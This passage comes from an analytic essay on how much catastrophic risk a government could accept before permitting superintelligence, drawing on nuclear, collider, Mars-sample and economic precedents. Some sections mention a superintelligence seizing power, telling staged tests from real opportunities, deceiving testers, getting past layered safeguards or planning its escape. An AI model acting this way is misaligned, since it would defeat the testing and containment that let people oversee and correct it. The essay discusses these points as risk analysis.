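| 2% | 87% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 6,900 |
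| 1 in a million | 0.01% | About 693,000 |

These figures assume that the risk of each release is independent of the others, which may not be true. Suppose every developer uses the same safety method, and experts think it equally likely that the method is sound, with no risk, or flawed, with a 4% risk per release. The first release then has an average risk of 2%, as in Häggström's example, but the chance of catastrophe within 35 releases is 38% rather than 51%. If all 35 go well, the experts can lower their estimate that the method is flawed from 50% to about 19%, and the estimated risk of the next release falls below 0.8%. In the extreme case, the method has a 2% chance of being flawed and a flaw would always cause a catastrophe at the first release, so the total risk stays at 2% however many releases follow.

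A good safety record justifies some relaxation if later systems resemble the earlier ones. They probably won't, since developers release new models largely because they are more capable. Thirty-four safe releases of systems too weak to overpower anyone would be poor evidence that a thirty-fifth, strong enough to overpower people, would be safe.

### Dividing a budget

A government can avoid this kind of accumulation by first setting a limit on the total risk. If it will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe overall and expects 100 systems, it can allow each one a risk of 1 in a million. The government does not need to know how the risks are related, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is never higher than their sum.

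The same arithmetic works within a system. *CENTRY* sets separate budgets for datasets, hardware and models, and continually re-estimates how much of each the system is using. But fine divisions can be needlessly rigid. American rocket launches used to face separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. A launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and almost none from gas or blast would have exceeded the old debris limit but would meet the new one.

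Dividing the risk budget among developers gives them incentives to game it. If each company got an equal share, a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. If each system got a share, a developer could call ten different models versions of one. Tradable permits would let the market divide the budget, but a regulator can't measure a developer's risk the way it can measure a power station's carbon emissions. The risk has to be estimated, and the developer has a strong incentive to keep the estimate low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests hiring outside assessors and asking each to judge only one step on the way to a disaster. That would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate, but it wouldn't stop a secret project from using up part of the world's budget without reporting it.

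Dividing the budget also requires knowing how many systems there will be. If a government expects 100 systems and allows each a one-in-a-million risk, but developers release 10,000, the total risk reaches about 1%, a hundred times the budget. A government could license exactly 100 systems and then restore the ban. Or it could give each system a fraction of the remaining budget, so that the budget never runs out. The LessWrong proposal does this for a chain of AI systems that each build the next. If each system gets half of what remains, the first may use 1 in 20,000 and the twentieth about one in 10 billion. A more gradual series still gives the hundredth system only about six in a billion, less than 1/150 of an equal share. Under both series, the latest systems face the strictest limits, though they are likely to be the most capable and so the hardest to make safe.

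All of this would be unnecessary if the transition were a risk taken once. That would require the first superintelligence to end the series, for instance by making every later system safe or by preventing anyone from building another. But a system able to do that would need great power over what people build, which is one of the things that make superintelligence dangerous.

### How much testing can show

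If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 2% takes about 150 trials without a failure, a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million, and a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. The jets in Boeing's statistics have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so even a perfect record over that time would not support a limit of one in a billion per hour.

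In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and the equipment was so expensive that they could rarely test more than ten.

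Fixing faults as they appear does not help much. Butler and Finelli used test records from six programs to project how reliability would improve as programmers removed each bug. In their projection, one program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing each one improves the program less. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

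Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that a tester who has seen *t* hours without a failure, and has no other information, should expect an even chance of another *t* hours without one. An even chance of a billion safe hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Someone who wants a million safe hours but tests for only a thousand must already be confident of the million before starting, because the test hardly changes the estimate.

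These results are over thirty years old, and computing is far cheaper now. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could simulate very long periods of operation, but noted that doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. A thousand copies of an AI system, each completing one test a second, would finish 3 billion trials in about five weeks, but the same doubts would apply.

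The number of trials might even be manageable for superintelligence. Suppose the danger is that a system takes an opportunity to seize power, and that it will have only 100 real opportunities. Keeping the total risk below one in a million requires a failure rate below one in 100 million per opportunity. Showing this takes 300 million trials without a failure, or about three and a half days on the same thousand copies. But the system must be unable to tell staged opportunities from real ones. Häggström objects that testing works only if the system is neither able nor inclined to deceive the testers, which is much of what the tests were supposed to establish.

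### What argument has to supply

Aviation has this problem too. Its one-in-a-billion limit covers hardware failures that engineers can calculate, but not software faults. The standard for aircraft software, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, prescribes good development practice instead of a numerical requirement because methods for estimating the probability of software errors do not give trustworthy enough results. Littlewood and Strigini called this an insufficient method of certification, adopted because nobody could prove the real requirement had been met. Supporters of the standard have since cited their argument to defend it, on the grounds that demanding an impossible proof is pointless. The airlines' record suggests the practices work fairly well, but that evidence came from flying the aircraft.

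Backup systems are the usual way to get very low failure rates from ordinary parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will together miss only one in a million if their misses are independent, but still 1% if they all miss the same actions.

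For software, independence is a poor assumption. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A superintelligence trying to get past its safeguards would be a hard input for all of them. Testers also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and independence would imply a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

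A developer's record with earlier systems is also weaker evidence than it seems. Assuming no prior knowledge of a method's success rate, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it will succeed again after *n* successes in *n* attempts as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty safe systems in a row, the chance that the next one is unsafe would still be about 4.5%, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 10,000 safe systems. The estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a way to measure how similar two programs are.

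A mathematical proof of safety does not require a track record. Littlewood and Strigini worried about mistakes in proofs but expected better tools to reduce them. Their more lasting concern was that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. A developer might prove that a superintelligence will never copy itself onto an outside computer, but proving that it will leave humans in control requires a formal definition of human control. If that definition is wrong, even a correct proof would not ensure that humans stay in control.

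British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s limited how far plants could rely on software. Operators could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. Separate protection works when a simple mechanical device can shut down the reactor, but it is hard to name an equivalent for a system that plans better than the people operating the switch. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that no single number limits what can be claimed for every system. What people can show depends on the system, and where they can show only a modest figure, Littlewood and Strigini would have society decide openly whether to accept that much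 risk.

Much of the evidence from careful design is about whether a system has a dangerous fault at all, rather than how often it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection". Such a probability suits a one-time transition well because it doesn't have to be converted from an hourly or yearly rate. If there is a 99.9% chance that a superintelligence has no tendency to act against people, the risk from that source is at most 0.1%, however many copies run and for however long.

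An argument of this kind would have to explain why the training method produces no such tendency, offer evidence that does not depend on the system's behaviour under test, and give reasons why findings from weaker systems still hold. To meet a limit of one in two million, a government would need to be 99.99995% sure of the argument, even after allowing for the chance that it contains a mistake. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people usually cannot be certain that a safety claim is true, and that assessment will continue to depend on expert judgment. An expert can reasonably be 99% or perhaps 99.9% sure of an argument, but few people have been right often enough to justify 99.99995% confidence.

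## Earlier decisions that carried a small risk to everyone

A few people have already had to make decisions like this. Physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, critics of particle colliders feared that a new machine might destroy the Earth, and space agencies that want to bring rocks back from Mars have to consider that the rocks might contain life.

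### The first atomic bomb

Early in the American atomic bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist on the project, dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, took it seriously.

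To settle the question, physicists compared how fast fusion adds energy to the hot air with how fast electrons in the air radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces part of their summary. At around 100 billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, though that is far hotter than any bomb then planned could make a large volume of air.

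The three physicists ended their paper by mentioning a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Häggström presents this as the state of knowledge when the project went ahead, but the paper dates from 1946. The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, so the people in charge relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

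The three-in-a-million figure now associated with Trinity comes from an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was greater than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced this, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability and no results from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

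But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton did say it, and that he thought three in a million was about as much risk as the bomb justified. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk above zero. The public could not object to either position before the test, because the project was secret and the interview appeared fourteen years later.

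### Particle colliders

The debate over the risk from colliders was public. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, a letter in *Scientific American* raised the danger that it would create black holes. The law professor Eric Johnson describes what followed in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, but added that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets, small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into the same matter, and could eventually consume the planet. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the question.

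Brookhaven had four physicists, including Wilczek, review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued from theory that a disaster required several unlikely things to be true at once. Strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to survive, a collision would have to make one, and it would have to be negatively charged. They also argued that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying it.

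How strongly the Moon's survival counts as evidence that RHIC was safe depends on how strangelets would behave. Depending on the assumptions, the reviewers' figures implied that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 billion or only below 1 in 100,000. The limits in their first version were ten times weaker, and they wrote that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a second team (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz) used the rate at which stars explode to get an upper bound of 2 in 100 million, and concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

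Kent objected that these bounds were far too weak for what was at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 6 billion people means 600,000 expected deaths, and even the second team's bound allows 120. Kent doubted that RHIC would have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But the second team was plainly wrong to claim that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, running RHIC for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

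Kent's own limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year came from British rules on nuclear waste, which set the highest acceptable chance of killing about five people at one in a million a year. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so he made the limit a billion times smaller. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, preferred an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent was not persuaded, because nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that far more die naturally.

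An upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to proceed even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. After this criticism, the reviewers removed their reassuring remarks, declined to decide what risk was acceptable, and based their case on theory. Kent believed that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

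The physicists were very probably right that RHIC was safe, but two of their arguments later proved weaker than they had seemed. Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes at colliders. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which made the collider look safer than the second team's bound had.

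CERN faced the same question over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and its management commissioned reviews in 2003 and 2008. Five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, wrote the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already caused collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. They also discuss a limit of this comparison, which is that anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and may fly straight through the planet, while a black hole made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

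They therefore gave three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost instantly. If they did not, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of them without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped them and been destroyed, yet astronomers can see old dense stars. The reviewers published no probability and concluded that there was no conceivable danger. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Johnson objects there that the chance of such a number being wrong is far larger than the number itself.

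### Rocks from Mars

Agencies planning to bring samples back from Mars have generally aimed to keep the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle into the Earth's environment to no more than one in a million. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel kept that limit but lowered the minimum particle size it covered from 0.2 micrometres to 0.01, because biologists had found that very small microbes and fragments of genetic material might matter. Critics such as the International Committee Against Mars Sample Return want scientists to check the samples for life before bringing them to Earth.

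Nobody knows whether there is life on Mars, so nobody could have derived the limit from the harm it would do. One in a million seems to be a convention. HSE uses the same number as its boundary for broadly acceptable risk, although its figure covers a death and the Mars limit covers an escape. An escaped particle would still have to contain something alive, which would have to survive on Earth and then do serious damage. If each of those three steps had a 1% chance, the risk of serious damage would be one in a trillion.

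The advantage of this approach is that engineers can test seals and capsules, but not the harmfulness of an unknown organism. It is also somewhat reassuring that rocks knocked off Mars by impacts have been landing on the Earth for billions of years. As with cosmic rays, the comparison is imperfect, because a sealed capsule could protect organisms that would die on a rock's long journey through space.

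### When the argument itself may be wrong

Johnson's complaint has a mathematical form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

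Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues used a milder example, with 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance, when the argument gives one in a billion |
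|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About one in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million (two independent arguments) | 1% | About 1 in 90 million |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. The second RHIC team's argument had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb test left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their calculations, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the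 predicted 4–8. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Most flaws in a safety argument, including the one Tegmark and Bostrom found, do not mean that the activity is dangerous. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody knows what value to use, but argue that a very low one also needs a justification. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider that too bold to assume without further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is high for an event that no accepted theory predicts, and the disagreement then comes down to judgment.

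Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, because the correction matters only when there is some particular reason to think that acting is more dangerous than refraining. No argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to, so the two risks cancel. Even after allowing a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, they would still raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

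Additional arguments help if they are independent, as the last row of the table shows. The LHC review's layers are therefore more convincing together than any one alone, although they all rely on some of the same physics. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively.

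### From colliders to superintelligence

The correction barely changes today's estimates for AI, because a risk of 10% stays close to 10% after a small allowance for error. It would matter once a developer claimed to have made superintelligence safe enough to permit. If the safety argument for a collider failed, there would still be a good chance that nothing bad would happen, since nobody has found a strangelet or a miniature black hole. If the safety argument for a superintelligence failed, it would be a powerful system with no known reason to be safe, so the chance of catastrophe could be close to the estimates people make now. If that chance is 10%, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, the overall risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however small the risk calculated in the argument.

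The evidence from nature does not apply to superintelligence either. Cosmic rays had produced collisions like those in the colliders before anyone built them, but there is no natural record of superintelligences that left their makers unharmed. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the comparison between energy gains and losses that reassured the bomb's designers. The Mars approach of limiting escape seems more promising, since developers can at least test containment, but a superintelligence, unlike a microbe, might plan its escape.

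*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. One criticism is that anyone could then block a project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. This is a real problem for colliders, where the claimed probabilities were tiny, but a much weaker objection for AI, where some developers themselves put the risk above 10%.

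In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to make a calculation like the one attributed to Compton. With three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he proposed that the companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He put it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that if several companies agreed on a number, they would create the political will for global safety rules.

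The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, since Bethe thought Compton had made up the original figure. Reports of that figure also differ. Buck gave it as three in a million, while the Guardian gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. The quantity is not a constant, because it depends on the system and its safeguards, and it covers loss of control rather than extinction. The companies would also be assessing their own projects, as Brookhaven and CERN did, and agreement among the companies would mean little if they all used the same method.

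The demand is still useful, because a company that publishes a calculation has to publish its assumptions. Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the collider argument because physicists had set it out step by step. But people cannot decide whether to go ahead from a calculated probability alone; someone must also have chosen a limit. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the outcome. By Buck's account, Compton had at least chosen a limit before seeing the answer, but Tegmark's proposal, as The Guardian describes it, doesn't include one.

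## The break-even probability: lives risked against benefits lost

The limits that regulators set for reactors and aircraft, and the one Kent proposed for colliders, depend mainly on how bad the disaster would be. A government could instead weigh the disaster against the benefits lost by banning superintelligence. The *break-even probability* is the chance of catastrophe at which the two balance.

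To calculate it, give every outcome a value on one scale. Catastrophe is worth 0, a successful superintelligence is worth S, and keeping the ban is worth W. If the chance of catastrophe is p, lifting the ban is worth (1 − p) × S on average, because the catastrophe adds nothing. Lifting the ban is the better choice when

(1 − p) × S > W, which is the same as p < 1 − W/S

Let S be the value of success and W the value of the world under the ban. The break-even probability is the share of S that people miss out on under the ban. It is 10% if the ban leaves them with nine-tenths of S and 50% if it leaves them with half. Only the ratio of W to S matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

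The formula compares only the average value of each choice. With S at 100 and W at 50, lifting the ban at a 49% risk is worth 51 on average, against 50 for keeping it, so the formula favors accepting a 49% chance of killing everyone for an average gain of one point. A cautious government could reasonably accept only a much lower risk. The formula also assumes that nothing is worse than extinction. If the catastrophe were instead a future of vast suffering worth −100, the break-even probability in this example would fall from 50% to 25%.

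### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) measures S and W in years of life for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even probability is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even at a 96% risk, an average person could expect 56 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence.

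Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it either.

The 97% is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remained untreated, the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. A better quality of life would raise both figures, to 99% and 67% if each year after success were worth two of today's.

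Bostrom's paper starts with this calculation, which compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Later models let the decision-maker choose a launch date. All of the models leave out future generations, and Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When readers online took 97% to be an acceptable risk, he replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level.

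A year of life may also be worth less to someone who already has a thousand of them. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, the paper uses a curve from health economics on which a lifespan of x years has a value proportional to x to the power of 0.74. Other versions discount the future, so that each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before. Here is how both adjustments change the break-even probability:

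| How extra years count | If success means 1,400 years | If success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Later years add less (power of 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| 3% discount a year | 44% | 15% |
| Both adjustments | 35% | 11% |

The discount matters far more than the curve, because at 3% a year the centuries after the first hardly count. Whether people should discount their own lives this way is debatable. Many people act as if a distant year mattered less, but someone who reaches the year 2500 will presumably care about it as much as people now care about this one.

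The curve seems to overstate people's willingness to gamble with their lives. It implies that a person would accept up to a 40% chance of death to double their remaining life. If someone would accept only 13%, a curve of the same type fitted to that preference still gives a break-even probability of 51% when the prize is 1,400 years of life, because that is 35 times the 40 years they would otherwise have left.

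A lower limit requires a maximum to how much a long life can be worth. Someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be worth more than twice an ordinary one should never accept a risk above 50%. Bostrom discusses a stronger version, the "full cup" view, which holds that years beyond about seventy add little. Longer lives would then matter mainly to people who would otherwise die young, and the break-even probability would be low unless life also became much better. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems full only because it now brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

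### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, models how long a planner acting in everyone's interest should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year. In an example that The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises, the economy grows by 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year. People might then accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for incomes about 50 times higher after 40 years.

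The planner stops when another year of growth is no longer worth another 1% chance of everyone dying. With these numbers, that happens when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year (10% growth divided by 1% risk). Jones starts with a multiple of about six. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years.

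This result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses value with a number called *risk aversion*, which is 1 under that assumption. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner stops after only four and a half years, when the accumulated risk is about 4%.

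The planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, because extra years of life make up for a risk of death far better than extra wealth does. If AI doubled life expectancy and did nothing else, the simple formula would give a break-even probability of 50%. The reduction in deaths accounts for most of the difference between Bostrom's high figures and the lower ones from growth models.

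Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a risk that people run once, which is closer to the decision about lifting a ban. Their planner chooses between 1.75% growth a year without AI that replaces all human labour, and 30% growth with it but a one-time risk of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to about 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic, and conclude that a planner would probably refuse the technology unless it was almost completely safe.

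These low figures depend on an assumption about how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a minimum at which life is worth no more than death. Their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 1.5, life today would then already have 99.5% of the greatest value that wealth could give it, so even enormous growth could add almost nothing. A year of life would also be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's starting point. The usual American figure of $10 million a life, spread over 40 remaining years, is $250,000 a year, which is several times what an average American consumes but far less than 430 times.

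The middle column of figures below repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with a year of life worth six times a year's consumption.

| Risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner, one-off risk | The same, with a year of life worth six times consumption | Jones, total risk at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% | 4% |

With the lower value of life, the limit still falls as risk aversion rises, but not to a fraction of a percent, so the 0.28% figure is weak support for a strict limit. Growiec and Prettner have a separate reason for caution. Economists estimate the value of a life from risks that people face individually, but humanity may reasonably be more averse to a risk that would kill everyone, because after an individual's death the family and the species carry on. Growiec and Prettner also warn that applying standard models of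 consumption to extinction is largely untested.

Even success in their model is contentious. The economy grows by 30% a year only if AI takes over the important decisions, since human decision-makers would slow growth. A government that counted permanent loss of control as a catastrophe would have to reject this outcome even if the AI was benevolent and everyone was rich.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. At a risk aversion of 1, with the same growth and discounting, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption would be growing by 30% a year, so people who gave up seven-eighths of it would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The result doesn't mean people would accept such a sacrifice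 now, when consumption grows far more slowly.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's figure of up to 2% is for a different benefit, the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he calls the highest risk a person would accept for those answers their "Faust parameter", after the scholar of legend who sold his soul for knowledge.

In the break-even formula, a 2% limit means that W, the value of today's world with its great questions unanswered, is 98% of S, the value of a world where they have been answered. Put that way, a 2% limit doesn't look reckless, though a 2% chance of killing 8 billion people still means 160 million deaths on average.

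Nobody can check Aaronson's number the way they can check an estimate of life expectancy, because it is a preference. Someone with little interest in physics or mathematics might choose zero, while someone who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases as well might choose a much higher figure, since the Faust parameter covers only the answers. Aaronson's number is useful mainly for showing how low the limit can be for a person who is enthusiastic about the benefits and values the present world highly.

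### Counting people who may exist later

*Person-affecting* views count only the interests of people who already exist. *Impersonal* views also count those who may exist later.

Bostrom's model can also include future people. If humanity would have the same long future whether superintelligence succeeded or the ban stayed in place, the value of that future is added to both S and W. The gain from success is still about 1,360 extra years for each of 8 billion people, but a catastrophe would now destroy far more, so the break-even probability falls.

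| Future that extinction would prevent | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None counted | 97% |
| 8 billion people at a time for 1,000 years | 57% |
| The same for 10,000 years | 12% |
| The same for a million years | 0.14% |
| A billion people at a time for a billion years | About 1 in 92,000 |

Future people affect the result even if they count for much less than living people. If a year of a future person's life counts for only 1% as much as a year of a living person's, the break-even probability in the last row becomes about 1 in 920. So the 97% figure holds only for someone who gives the distant future almost no weight, or who expects humanity to have a short future anyway.

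That second possibility can raise the limit again, since superintelligence might remove the background risks that threaten humanity under a ban. The limit is higher still for someone who thinks superintelligence would make the future much larger, for instance by settling other planets. On that view, W is a small fraction of S, so a permanent ban looks like a terrible loss.

But a ban need not be permanent. If humanity can build superintelligence more safely a century later, the ban only postpones the large future. A century is a negligible part of a billion years, so on an impersonal view even a small reduction in risk is worth a long delay. On a view that counts only people alive today, a century's delay is the same as a permanent ban. The two views therefore disagree sharply about temporary bans, even when they agree about permanent ones.

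Growth models also count future welfare, but they discount it. With a risk aversion of 1 and the same growth and discounting as before, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity 42 years after an AI takeover in return for 30% growth until then. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Few people would accept either trade on behalf of their descendants, which is a good reason to doubt that a 3% discount rate suits this decision.

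The main argument for the person-affecting view is that people who never exist are not worse off for it, so extinction does not harm them. Its main difficulty is that it implies there is little wrong with a generation gambling away the whole human future for its own benefit, or agreeing to be the last. Impersonal views avoid this implication, but they can require living people to give up almost anything for the sake of people who may never exist.

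### Benefits that do not need superintelligence

W is the value of the world with the ban. That world would still have a lot of AI, because bans on superintelligence generally allow systems that do one job well. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

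A benefit of this kind belongs in both S and W, so it gives no reason to lift the ban. How much it lowers the break-even probability depends on how long people would live with superintelligence. Suppose permitted AI and ordinary medical progress added ten years to the 40 that people now have left. If people would have 60 years left with superintelligence, the break-even probability falls by half, from 33% to 17%. If they would have 1,400, it barely changes, from 97.1% to 96.4%.

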